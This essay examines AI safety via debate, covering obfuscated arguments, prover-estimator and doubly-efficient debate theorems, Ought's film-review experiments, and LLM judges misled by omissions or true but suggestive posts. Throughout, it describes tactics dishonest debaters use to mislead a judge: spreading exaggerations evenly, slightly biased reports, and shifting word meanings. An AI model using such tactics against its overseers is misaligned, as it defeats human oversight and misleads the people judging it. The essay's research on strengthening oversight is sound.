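A debater doesn't have to quote everything they rely on. In the cat-or-dog game, the debaters can describe as many pixels as they like before revealing one, and an unchallenged description counts as conceded. Irving and colleagues imagine a dishonest Bob challenging Alice's claim about the cat's green eye. Bob says the green is a blade of grass, with a dog playing nearby, and Alice replies that grass would also show green just above or below that spot. They continue until they disagree about a particular pixel and Bob has no plausible story left, and then Alice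 reveals that pixel. Irving and colleagues conclude that the one-pixel limit "is not serious", and that the real limits are the length of the debate and the judge's ability to follow it.

An honest debater can likewise describe the context and quote it only if the opponent disputes the description. "The next sentence says the benefit had gone by week three" takes 58 characters. Five such descriptions take about 300 characters and one full correction takes another 300, so the honest debater in the earlier example can reply to all five quotations within the 1,000-character budget. This helps even if the judge dislikes the one-flaw rule and expects an answer to everything.

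If the dishonest debater accepts the descriptions, the quotations are no longer persuasive. If they deny all five, the honest debater can't prove every description within the limits of the debate, but can prove one. The judge then knows that the opponent lied about the text and has reason to disbelieve the other four denials. The honest debater is under the same pressure to be accurate, because the opponent can quote the text to expose a false description.

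Silence is a concession only if the opponent could have replied. Whoever speaks last can misdescribe the document unchallenged, so the rules should either bar new descriptions in the final turn or allow a reply to them. The opponent also needs enough budget left for a quotation, and the description must be specific enough for a short quotation to disprove it. For example, a short quotation can disprove "the next sentence withdraws this" but not "the chapter as a whole is more cautious."

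### When neither side can find the flaw

This all assumes that the honest debater can find the correcting text. Barnes and Christiano found a type of argument in which the equivalent search, for the mistake, can be hopeless. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument has so many steps, and so few bad ones, that neither can say where the mistake is. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, and the judge has no clear way to tell the two cases apart.

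Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The dishonest debater chooses a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, and therefore none at all. One of the two statements must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, since the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking a proof about the test. But as far as they could tell, someone could construct less obvious arguments of this type for every physics question they were studying.

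In one method they describe, a dishonest debater defends a false claim *F* by picking a statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserting both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. The debater then supports each with two more statements built the same way, which makes four statements, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and after twenty there are more than a million, but still only one is false.

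The honest debater's task is usually easier when both debaters can read the document, because the search can't grow like this. Suppose a 1,000-page filing has nine pages that look damaging out of context and one page that corrects the impression, all placed at random. A dishonest debater who starts at the beginning will reach the first damaging page after about 100 pages on average, while the honest debater will need about 500 to reach the correction. The honest debater has to search five times as far, but never has to read more than 1,000 pages, and one full reading also prepares them for every other quotation from the filing. If the correction is next to the quotation, as in the hospital example, they hardly have to search.

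A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post makes the related suggestion that debaters write out their whole arguments beforehand, so that each can quote short passages from the other's text to expose contradictions and unsupported statements. The person who replied agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down. When debaters quote from a document, the text is already written, so this limit doesn't apply.

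Being able to read the document doesn't help, though, if the document itself contains an obfuscated argument. If a debater accurately quotes the conclusion of a flawed 400-page proof, no other passage will correct that conclusion, so the honest debater must find an error that the proof's own author missed. Even when the document does contain the correction, it may be scattered over many pages, and after finding all of it the honest debater still has the problem of showing it to the judge.

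### What theorists have proved about the debaters' effort

Several theorists have tried to design rules under which honesty doesn't require much more computation than dishonesty. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) devised protocols in which the honest side can always win in a polynomial number of steps, meaning its work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. This holds even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many steps. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form a human could check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, that version may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning was short.

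Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to avoid this by changing the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one probability and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. At the end, human judgement settles what is left, and Alice earns points for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors. Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false, which leaves Alice no good way to earn points, so Bob wins if neither of them can locate a flaw.

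Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results about this game:

- An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer all the smaller claims herself and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't greatly change the conclusion.
- For any dishonest Alice there is a Bob who does well against her on average, with computing effort comparable to hers, even if her argument is obfuscated or unstable.

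The paper's first version defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, and a July 2026 revision corrects it. Calling Bob's effort "comparable" is also generous when Alice splits her claim into many parts, because the bound on his effort grows more than eightfold with each additional smaller claim per round. The theorem is therefore useful only if the number of smaller claims per round stays small. The proof also shows that a suitable Bob exists without giving a practical way to build him. The procedure that defines his probabilities requires the right answers in advance, so training would have to find him some other way.

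An honest Alice can also lose if every argument she can find is unstable. For example, a proof with a hundred indispensable steps fails if any one step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that she can lose in such cases because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable.

The protocol of Li and colleagues, which checks the papers at random, strengthens the second result. It works for each individual question rather than on average, and Bob's strategy no longer depends on Alice's. Suppose Alice makes a false claim and supports it with 99 smaller claims, saying that two thirds of them are true. Bob picks one at random, and Alice supports it in the same way, for three levels in all. The full tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. Bob's picks lead to a false one in at least 1 of every 64 debates on average, so about 300 repetitions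 would expose Alice 99% of the time. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Flaws in very sensitive arguments will therefore still take a lot of work to find under any such protocol.

These theorems concern claims that are true or false and that break down into simpler claims until a human can settle one correctly. They don't address quotations. A misleading quotation passes any check of its wording because the words are in the document. The theorems could apply if the debater quoting a passage also had to claim that it means the same in context as it does alone. That claim would be false and the opponent could attack it, but someone would still have to show that it breaks down in a stable way into claims a human can judge.

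### What theorists have proved about the judge's effort

In theory, the judge's work can be small. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for any problem debate can efficiently decide, a judge can reach the right verdict by inspecting only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. They put the number at around 20 for an input of a million bits.

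The method is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. If the computation is a circuit of a million simple logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the gate Bob means and three more for its two inputs and the output Alice claimed. The judge checks only those 23 bits. Bob can always find a wrong step to name if Alice's answer is wrong, but not if everything she wrote is correct.

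Pointing to a passage is just as easy. A position in a story of 27,700 characters takes 15 bits to specify, and one in a library a thousand times as long takes only ten more. This is a good reason to let debaters cite a location rather than argue at length about what the document says. But the theorem doesn't account for the length of the transcript, and it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show that finding the passage is easy.

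It also assumes that the judge's last step is mechanical. Anyone can check whether a gate that should output 1 when both inputs are 1 has done so. But a judge who has followed the pointer to a cancelling passage still has to read it, understand how it changes the quotation's meaning and give it enough weight, and the 15 bits don't measure that work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much work it would take to judge a debate that relied on human judgements or on debaters with limited computing power.

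## What if no short passage corrects the quotation?

An honest debater may find all the correcting text and still be unable to fit it into a quotation. Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues at the research organisation Ought encountered this problem when they asked people to judge claims about film reviews from short excerpts. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), they describe false claims that went unrefuted because the correcting text was spread across an entire review. Others went unrefuted because the flaw was a gap in the evidence, which can't be quoted.

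### Judging film reviews from fragments

In each trial, an expert read a randomly chosen review from Roger Ebert's website and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or equally confident that it was false. Either way, the expert argued for it by building a claim tree, with the main claim at the top, subclaims under it and quotations from the review under each subclaim. A second expert read the same review and attacked each step using only quotations.

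The judges didn't read the review, and each judgment covered one step. One judge might see a subclaim with its quotations and the rebuttal, and estimate the probability that the subclaim was true. Another might see the main claim and its subclaims, assume the subclaims were all true, and estimate the probability that the main claim was true. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed, so one bad step could lead them to reject an argument, much as under the one-flaw rule.

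Ought calls this factored evaluation. The experiment tested one side's quotations against the other's, which gave the honest side less help than a live debate would. In a live debate, the judge usually reads the whole exchange and the debaters can answer each other in their own words.

The researchers analysed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments. People who saw a main claim with no evidence made 826 of these judgments. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, so they couldn't just guess the answers. Another 344 judgments concerned shallow trees (depth 1), in which quotations directly supported the main claim. The remaining 1,552 concerned full trees with subclaims (depth 2), which averaged 4.2 steps.

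With the full trees, 11 claims passed and ten of them were true, a precision of 91%. Only ten of the 24 true claims passed, a recall of 42%. The shallow trees had a precision of 82% and a recall of 36%, and these differences are too small to show that the subclaims helped.

Eleven accepted claims are very few to base a percentage on. Even if the researchers had settled their method in advance, a 95% confidence interval for the precision would run from about 59% to almost 100%. In fact they settled part of it afterwards. Judges of the same step often disagreed widely, so the researchers had to decide whose estimate to use and how high it had to be. They chose both numbers after seeing the data, so as to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. The 91% figure comes from using the 1st percentile, which is almost the lowest estimate that anyone gave, with a pass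 mark of 23%. Other choices gave different results:

| Estimate used for each step | Pass mark | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 50th percentile | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%, so the accuracy in the last row is barely better than a judge could get without reading the arguments. The method worked best when the most sceptical judge decided, probably because the others were too trusting. On most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false. A debate with one judge can't pick out the most sceptical of seven or eight people, so the bottom two rows may be a better guide to how accurate such a debate would be.

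The claims weren't a representative sample either. Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose wrote both the claims and the arguments for them, and they chose claims that suited small trees. Owain Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented there that the results did "not seem very conclusive" and that no further updates had appeared. The researchers' case-by-case account of what went wrong is more useful than their percentages.

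### A correction scattered through a review

For that account, the researchers used the 25th percentile and a pass mark of 50%, a different setting from the one that produced the 91%. Nine false claims passed, and the researchers examined them to find out why.

Many claims fitted a pattern that they described with two inequalities. With *S* as the claim, *q* as the quotation and *t* as the full review:

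P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6 and P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

The quotation alone made a false claim seem more than 60% likely, and the full review made it seem less than 10% likely. But it was hard to find a 200-character excerpt that lowered the probability as much. Sometimes about 300 characters would have been enough, which a slightly larger quotation budget would allow. In other cases the context was spread over the whole review, perhaps 5,000 characters, so the budget would have to be 25 times as large and the judge would end up reading the review.

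One false claim, in Ought's simplified version, was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The evidence was that the activists were "rich kids angry at their parents" and that the film became "a movie about slumming brats". Both phrases come from Ignatiy Vishnevetsky's 2013 review of *The East*, a film about an anarchist cell. Vishnevetsky was complaining about immature adults, but "kids" and "brats" could just as well refer to teenagers.

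Vishnevetsky never gives anyone's age. He describes the group's medic as "a Stanford-trained former aid worker", a 36-character phrase that can't describe a high-school student. But the medic is one of six members he names, and a judge could imagine one adult helping five teenagers. He also calls another member a "den mother", which is as figurative as "brats", and says the group lives in a dilapidated mansion in the woods, where schoolchildren would be unlikely, but not unable, to live. An expert could have fit all three details into 200 characters. Someone reading the whole review sees them along with its tone and easily understands that the members are adults. But a judge who sees only three fragments has to work out what they are meant to prove, and the second expert wasn't allowed to explain.

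The honest debater can still win by quoting only part of the context. Suppose a quotation has made a false claim 60% likely, and the document contains ten independent remarks, each 1.3 times as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true. All ten together would bring the claim just below 10%. One remark would bring it only to 54%, and the dishonest debater would still win, but two would bring it to 47%. Ought was looking for an excerpt that cancelled the quotation as fully as the whole review did, while an honest debater needs only to bring the claim below 50%. Two remarks are barely enough, though, and if the dishonest debater's quotations had made the claim 75% likely, the honest debater would need five.

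Nobody seems to have measured how often, in debates, the context needed to correct a quotation is spread across the text, but there is some indirect evidence. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both took their questions from a reading test that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) describe in *QuALITY*. People who had read each text in full rated how much of it a reader would need to answer each question. For hard questions, which most people got wrong when they had only 45 seconds, 26.1% of the ratings were for at least a third of the text, compared with 21.7% for easy questions. The raters thought 81.3% of hard questions and 73.9% of easy ones required at least a long paragraph or two.

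In Michael and colleagues' experiment, a third of an average story is about 9,200 characters. A debater who can quote only 250 characters a turn would need 37 turns to show that much. But these ratings probably overstate the problem. Answering a question from scratch usually takes more context than refuting one wrong answer, and Pang and colleagues had asked the question writers to draw on several parts of the text. The raters also agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance.

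Scattered evidence can make true claims hard to prove as well. In Ought's experiment, 12 true claims failed at the same setting, and the researchers attributed six of the failures to ambiguous or indirect evidence. In one review, a paragraph about a heroine's petty humiliations is clearly favourable to the film, although no single sentence in it conveys much praise. To show that the reviewer liked the film, an honest debater would have to quote the whole paragraph, which is more than three times the length limit.

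### Evidence that isn't there

The researchers counted ambiguous or figurative evidence as a reason for only three of the nine false claims that passed. A more common problem was that the evidence for the claim simply didn't exist. Judges overlooked a gap of this kind in eight of the nine. (Excessively complicated steps also contributed to eight.)

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. None of these shows that the political statement pleased the reviewer, although together they seem to. The reviewer was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

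The second expert couldn't point this out directly, because the reviewer never denies caring about the politics in the review. A debater limited to quotations would have to quote an entire document to prove that a statement doesn't appear in it. Ought proposed letting rebuttals contain claims as well as quotations, so that a debater could tell the judge what the text lacks.

A careful judge could have noticed the gap in the subclaims without help, but people aren't good at noticing what is missing. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave some of their 1,261 participants only about half the information that others received about a hypothetical situation. They argue that people rarely stop to consider what they might be missing, and so assume that what they have is enough. Consumer researchers call a similar tendency omission neglect. Prompting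 people to think about missing information helps, as *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* notes, but someone has to do it. An opponent in a debate has good reason to, provided the rules allow them to speak.

AI judges may be particularly bad at noticing omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well language models find errors in written notes of medical consultations. Each judge read the conversation and scored two versions of a note, one accurate and one with a single error. When the error was something added or altered, eight judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Fox and colleagues argue that omissions are harder to detect because they leave no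 text for the judge to point at.

Rewording the instructions and taking several votes made little difference. Having the model list the facts in the conversation and then check the note for each one helped more, but the two methods that did this caught only 24.6% and 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of the complete ones. People may not find omissions harder to catch than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught both at about the same rate, though they missed most of each.

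These results apply only loosely to debate. Fox and colleagues, whose company runs such judges commercially, had most of them answer without reasoning first. Their judges could also check the note against the full conversation, whereas the judge of a hidden-text debate can't see the original. But the same kind of checklist could help with the claim about the Chinese ban. A judge could list everything the claim requires, including that the political statement was what the reviewer was glad about, and then look for evidence of each item.

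An older experiment suggests that pointing to the gap helps too. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models a poem, a list of numbers or a piece of code, along with a copy that had some lines missing, and asked which lines were gone. The models, all since superseded, did much worse at this than at spotting lines the researchers had inserted. When the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, performance improved by 35.7% on average. A debater who tells the judge exactly where the evidence runs out provides a similar marker.

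### True posts and a false connection

A judge can also fill the gap without noticing. On 7 January 2015, gunmen attacked the offices of the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Suppose a judge reads that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was present when the attack began, and then that Merabet had died. The judge could easily conclude that he was the first victim. Even if both statements are true, they don't establish this, because neither gives the order in which people died.

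Hu, He and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. They showed 14 language models sets of social-media posts about six real events. Every post was consistent with the source records, but together the posts suggested a rumour that none of them established. There were 1,090 rumours, some false and others unverified. Each model first reported its own conclusions. The researchers then showed it the rumour and asked whether the posts supported it.

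Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Acceptance rates ranged from 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.5% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. In the Merabet example, the model accepted the rumour in all five runs. In another example, about a hostage crisis in a Sydney café, a model read that someone had counted 13 people and concluded that there were 13 hostages.

Rechecking the same posts didn't solve the problem. When the researchers took a majority vote over five runs, the models accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the model family. When they gave another model the original posts and the five reports, it still accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. The five reports could agree because they all contained the same unsupported inference, so their agreement added no evidence. All the models in the study were small or fairly old, and stronger ones might do better.

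The Merabet case doesn't quite fit the definition of a cherry-picked quotation, which assumes a judge who reasons correctly from whatever they have read. Such a judge wouldn't believe the rumour after reading only those two statements. The excerpts are fair and the mistake is in the inference, so a debater may not need to supply more context, only to point out that no post gives the order of the deaths.

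No opposing debater took part in the experiment, and one might have made a large difference. The researchers separately analysed 223 misleading sets of posts and recorded how the sources refuted the rumour. The sources contradicted it explicitly in 85 sets and contained a later correction in another 100. So in 83% of cases, an opponent who could search the sources would probably have found something short to quote. In the other 38, the opponent would have had to infer from the sources that the rumour was false. The 83% is only a rough guide, because the 223 sets cover just 37 rumours and the researchers had selected sets that had already misled a model.

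Hu and colleagues also had another model assess whether each post alone, if accurate, would prove the claim. If the posts strongly promoted a claim but none of them proved it, the researchers warned the judging model and suggested the answer "uncertain", which hadn't previously been an option. This improved the accuracy of four models by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points, counting "uncertain" as correct for a rumour and incorrect for a true claim.

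The gain is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that never accepted any claim would have scored 66.4% on the test's 158 rumours and 80 true claims. With the warning, the four models scored 68.3% to 76.8% in the version of the test where they did best. The researchers introduced the warning together with a third answer option, so part of the improvement may come from the extra option alone.

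Looking for one decisive post also misses most true claims. The checker found such a post for only 38.8% of them, compared with 6.3% of the rumours. Some conclusions depend on several pieces of evidence. For example, showing that a plane descended rapidly requires altitude readings from different times. If a debate judge insisted on a single passage that proved the claim, honest debaters would lose many cases like the six true claims in Ought's experiment whose evidence was ambiguous or indirect.

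### Five ways to need a correction

Whether a short quotation can help depends on where the correction is, and on whether there is anything to quote at all.

| Problem | What would correct the judge | Example | Can a short quotation do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby context | Text next to the quotation | The rest of the sentence about the hospital treatment | Yes |
| Distant context | A short passage elsewhere in the document | The appendix that uses a code name | Yes, if the honest debater finds it |
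| Spread context | Many remarks that are weak individually | The ages of the activists | Only in part |
| Missing evidence | Noticing that nothing supports a necessary part of the claim | The reviewer's reason for being glad | Usually not |
| Implied connection | Noticing that the excerpts don't establish the link between them | The "first victim" | Only if the document contradicts the link |

The first three depend on the quotation budget. A 300-character correction exceeds Ought's 200-character limit but fits easily into the 150 words that Khan and colleagues allowed per round. For missing evidence and implied connections, a larger budget makes little difference unless it lets the judge read almost everything.

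## Can a debater make claims about the whole text instead of quoting it?

A debater can't quote missing evidence, but can point out that it is missing by making a whole-text claim, which is a statement about the entire document that the opponent may challenge. One example, at 43 characters, is "No passage says the activists are at school". If the claim is false, the opponent can refute it with one quotation, so an opponent who offers none has in effect conceded it, as in the single-pixel game.

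### Claims that one quotation can refute

Both debaters can claim that the text doesn't say something. The dishonest debater could truthfully reply that no passage says how old the activists are. Neither side can refute the other, and the judge has to decide how much each omission matters.

How much an omission should change the judge's mind depends on how often reviewers would have mentioned the missing fact. Suppose four in five reviewers of films about high-school activists mention that the activists are at school, and no reviewer of a film about adults does. A review that doesn't mention school is then five times as likely if the activists are adults. A judge who gave the false claim that they are in high school a 60% probability after the misleading quotation should lower it to 23% on learning of the omission. If reviewers rarely give ages in either case, the omission should hardly change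 the judge's mind.

But the dishonest debater can answer "No passage says the activists are at school" by quoting "rich kids angry at their parents" and calling it the missing passage. The judge must then decide whether those words say that the activists are at school, which is the question the quotation originally raised. In the example about the Chinese ban, if the honest debater said that no passage shows the reviewer was glad about the political statement, the opponent could quote the reviewer's excitement about something else. One quotation can settle a negative claim only if the judge can tell whether it is a real counterexample.

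Narrower wording makes counterexamples easier to recognise. A debater could claim that the words "school" and "student" appear nowhere in the text, and the software that verifies quotations could check this without the opponent's help. But a reviewer can describe schoolchildren without using either word, so the narrower claim proves less than a broader one would.

Checking negative claims also depends heavily on the opponent's ability to search. Li and colleagues measure how easily a few hidden errors could overturn a conclusion, with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. In their example of the published papers, where two thirds supposedly support an assumption, the value is 4, which matches the one in four chance that a random check exposes a false claim. If a conclusion needs all *n* of its supporting statements to be true, the value is *n*. Claiming that no passage in a 64-passage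 document says X amounts to making 64 statements that must all be true. A judge who checked one passage at random might have only a 1 in 64 chance of finding the exception.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give a similar example. An organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts, and checks one of its *J* requirements at random. If there is a conflict, the organiser's chance of finding it is at least 1 in *J*, which isn't much for a long schedule. An opponent who has read the whole schedule can point to the conflict.

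Under Li and colleagues' protocol, a debater who relied on such a sensitive claim would lose if the value exceeded a preset limit. This rule makes sense when nobody can find the flaw, but it seems too strict when both debaters can search the whole document.

### Counting by halves

Many claims about a whole text are about how much of something it contains. Suppose a profile of a mayor has 64 passages, and the debaters disagree about whether it is mostly favourable to her. The dishonest debater claims that 40 passages are favourable, when only 25 are.

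The opponent could quote a few unfavourable passages, but the claim allows for 24 of them. Instead, the opponent asks the claimant to divide the 40 between the first and second halves of the profile, and then picks a half where the number is too high. The claimant divides that number in the same way, and they continue until one passage is left. The debate might go like this:

| Round | First half: claimed (actual) | Second half: claimed (actual) | Opponent picks |
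|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passages 1–32: 20 (13) | Passages 33–64: 20 (12) | 33–64 |
| 2 | Passages 33–48: 11 (7) | Passages 49–64: 9 (5) | 49–64 |
| 3 | Passages 49–56: 5 (3) | Passages 57–64: 4 (2) | 57–64 |
| 4 | Passages 57–60: 2 (1) | Passages 61–64: 2 (1) | 61–64 |
| 5 | Passages 61–62: 1 (1) | Passages 63–64: 1 (0) | 63–64 |
| 6 | Passage 63: 1 (0) | Passage 64: 0 (0) | 63 |

The judge reads passage 63, sees that it isn't favourable and rules against the claimant.

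The claimant can't escape by dividing the number differently. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the claimed numbers for the two halves and *a*₁ and *a*₂ the actual ones. In the first round,

(*c*₁ − *a*₁) + (*c*₂ − *a*₂) = 40 − 25 = 15

The overstatements in the two halves add up to 15, so the claimant must have overstated at least one half. The opponent picks that half, and the same reasoning applies to its two parts. Repeating this must lead to a single passage that the claimant calls favourable when it isn't.

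The judge only has to check six sums and read one passage. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers, where the judge does some addition and subtraction and tests one number at the end. They also suggest it as a general way to combine many pieces of evidence. One debater summarises the evidence, the other can challenge any part of the summary, and the two debaters narrow the dispute to a single consideration. Irving and colleagues think this works perfectly when the pieces combine through "a simple operation like addition", but they aren't sure it works in general.

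They count the number of rounds as a drawback, because even a simple statistic, such as an average over a large data set, takes a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the set's size. Halving the text each round takes six rounds for 64 passages, ten for 1,024 and twenty for about a million. Three rounds, the length of the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, would be enough for only eight passages. Dividing the text into quarters would cover 64 passages in three rounds, but the judge would have longer sums to check. The debaters also need to name each part in a way the judge understands. "Passages 33 to 64" is clear, but they could argue over which passages are "about her early career".

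The judge can't avoid this growth entirely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an answer can depend on any of *n* bits of input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. A judge who reads only six bits can tell apart only 64 cases, so if the input were longer than 64 bits, some of it could never affect the verdict. Letting the judge check at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

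The judge can, however, reduce the debate to a single exchange. The claimant could mark every passage as favourable or not, software could confirm that there are 40 favourable marks, and the opponent could point to a wrong one. The judge wouldn't have to read the list of marks.

### If the opponent can't count

In the table, the opponent knew how many passages in each half were favourable. Barnes and Christiano describe what can happen when debaters can count small ranges exactly but only estimate large ones. A dishonest debater spreads the exaggeration evenly, so neither half looks wrong. The honest debater has to guess which half to challenge, and each guess leaves about half the errors behind. If the text is long and the errors are few, the dispute will probably end at a correct statement.

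Suppose the dishonest debater in the mayor example counts all 25 favourable passages correctly and adds 15 false ones. An opponent who picks halves by tossing a coin has a 15 in 64 chance, or 23%, of ending at a false one. The opponent can do better by picking each half with a probability proportional to the number of favourable passages the debater claims it contains. Each of the 40 claimed passages is then equally likely to come up, and since at least 15 of them aren't favourable, the chance of exposing the debater is at least 37.5%. Ten repetitions would raise this minimum to 99%.

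This is essentially Li and colleagues' sampling method applied to passages, and it is again weak against small lies. If the claimant says 26 instead of 25, each attempt may have only a 1 in 26 chance of exposing the lie, while an opponent who can count exposes it every time.

Repeated checks can also reject true claims, because judges make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues study a reviewer who rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. Under this rule, each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but it also makes a true claim more likely to fail. Suppose the judge misreads one passage in twenty. After five random checks, a true claim of 40 favourable passages survives 77% of the time, and the false one survives 9% of the time. After ten checks, the figures are 60% and less than 1%. An opponent who knows where the error is can avoid this trade-off by pointing to it, since the judge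 then has to read only one passage.

Language models have been better at finding passages than at combining information from them. *LongBench Pro* (2026) reports average scores above 80 for finding information in long texts, but only about 58 for combining meaning from across a text. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests almost exactly the skill the counting game requires. Models have to classify many separate pieces of a text and then count or compare the results, and the leading models of the time struggled even with texts of moderate length.

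Dividing up the work has helped models answer questions about long documents. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), GPT-5 systems were tested on 199 Oolong questions, with documents of up to four million tokens (words or parts of words). A model that read each document whole scored 59%, a system that called the model repeatedly on parts of the document scored 64%, and a coding agent scored 72%. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), published in October, leading models still hadn't reached the top of the benchmark. These results suggest that debaters will handle negative claims, which require finding one passage, better than counts. They also give reason to expect that the opponent's job will get easier with each round, as the stretch of text to be counted gets shorter.

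Narrowing a dispute may help weaker judges most. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares ordinary debate with a format in which two AI advisers settle their differences step by step. The new format improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. Because the advisers were cooperating, the comparison doesn't show how a judge would cope if one of them tried to mislead.

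### Passages that don't add up

When the counting game ends, the judge reads one passage out of context, which can mislead just as a cherry-picked quotation can. Suppose passage 63 is "The new bridge was another of her triumphs", and passage 62 describes the bridge falling into the river. A judge who sees only passage 63 will call it favourable, and the honest debater will lose. The honest debater can avoid this by steering towards a different error, unless all 15 false passages are sarcastic in the same way.

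The debaters could argue about the last passage as they would about any other quotation, and here quoting passage 62 would be enough. Some evidence suggests that a judge seldom needs much more than the relevant context. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked AI judges to find errors in text that other models had written from source documents. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges found 98% as many errors as they did with all of it.

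In Michael and colleagues' experiment, 11% of an average story is about 3,000 characters, which a debater would need twelve turns to quote at the maximum length. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, no debater chose the material to mislead the judge, but the choice matters a lot. When they gave judges a plausible but wrong document of the same length, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. It would therefore be safer to have software show the judge the text around the disputed passage than to let a debater choose which text to show.

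Irony that runs through a whole text is harder to deal with. Suppose 40 passages in the profile really do praise the mayor, 24 criticise her, and the author means all of it ironically. If each passage counts as +1 or −1, the literal total is 40 − 24 = 16. The true total is

−1 × (40 − 24) = −16

Every count the claimant gives, for each half and each passage, is correct, but the conclusion is wrong. The mistake is in how the claimant combines the passages, so the opponent has no overstated half to pick. The opponent has to challenge the unstated assumption that the author means the praise. That assumption is also a claim about the whole text, but it can't be divided into claims about each half and added up.

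Unreliable narrators cause the same problem. If the narrator of a novel says in 64 different passages that he loved his brother, a debater can correctly count 64 declarations of love, but a reader of the whole book may conclude that the narrator hated his brother, partly because he declares his love so often.

Many passages are also borderline in tone. Suppose each of the 15 disputed passages could reasonably count as favourable or not, and the claimant counts them all as favourable. Whichever one the opponent picks, the judge will find the claimant's reading reasonable. But if a fair reader were equally likely to judge each passage favourable or not, independently of the others, the chance of calling all 15 favourable would be 1 in 32,768. Irving and colleagues point out the same weakness in debates about random processes, where a dishonest debater can choose a series of events that are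 each plausible but extremely unlikely together.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a related form of bias. In their formal debate, one side reports a probability at every step, and the judge overrules a report only if it is wrong by more than a fixed margin. A debater can therefore bias every report slightly and still win. In their model the verdict remains correct, but the judge learns something from the biased reports about a question that isn't under debate, and the amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the mayor example, the same tactic changes the verdict. Their partial remedy is to check a series of reports together for a persistent bias. An opponent could likewise be allowed to show the judge several borderline passages at once and object to the pattern.

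### Words that change their meaning

The proof that both halves can't be right holds only if "favourable" means the same thing throughout. In experiments with human debaters arguing about physics, Barnes and Christiano found it very difficult to describe an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters. Dishonest debaters exploited this by choosing whichever meaning suited the point under attack.

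In one example, a dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater says three are between 0 and 5, and two are between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first number, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5; if the second, 5 and 7. Each answer is correct under some meaning of "between", but the debater has counted 5 twice.

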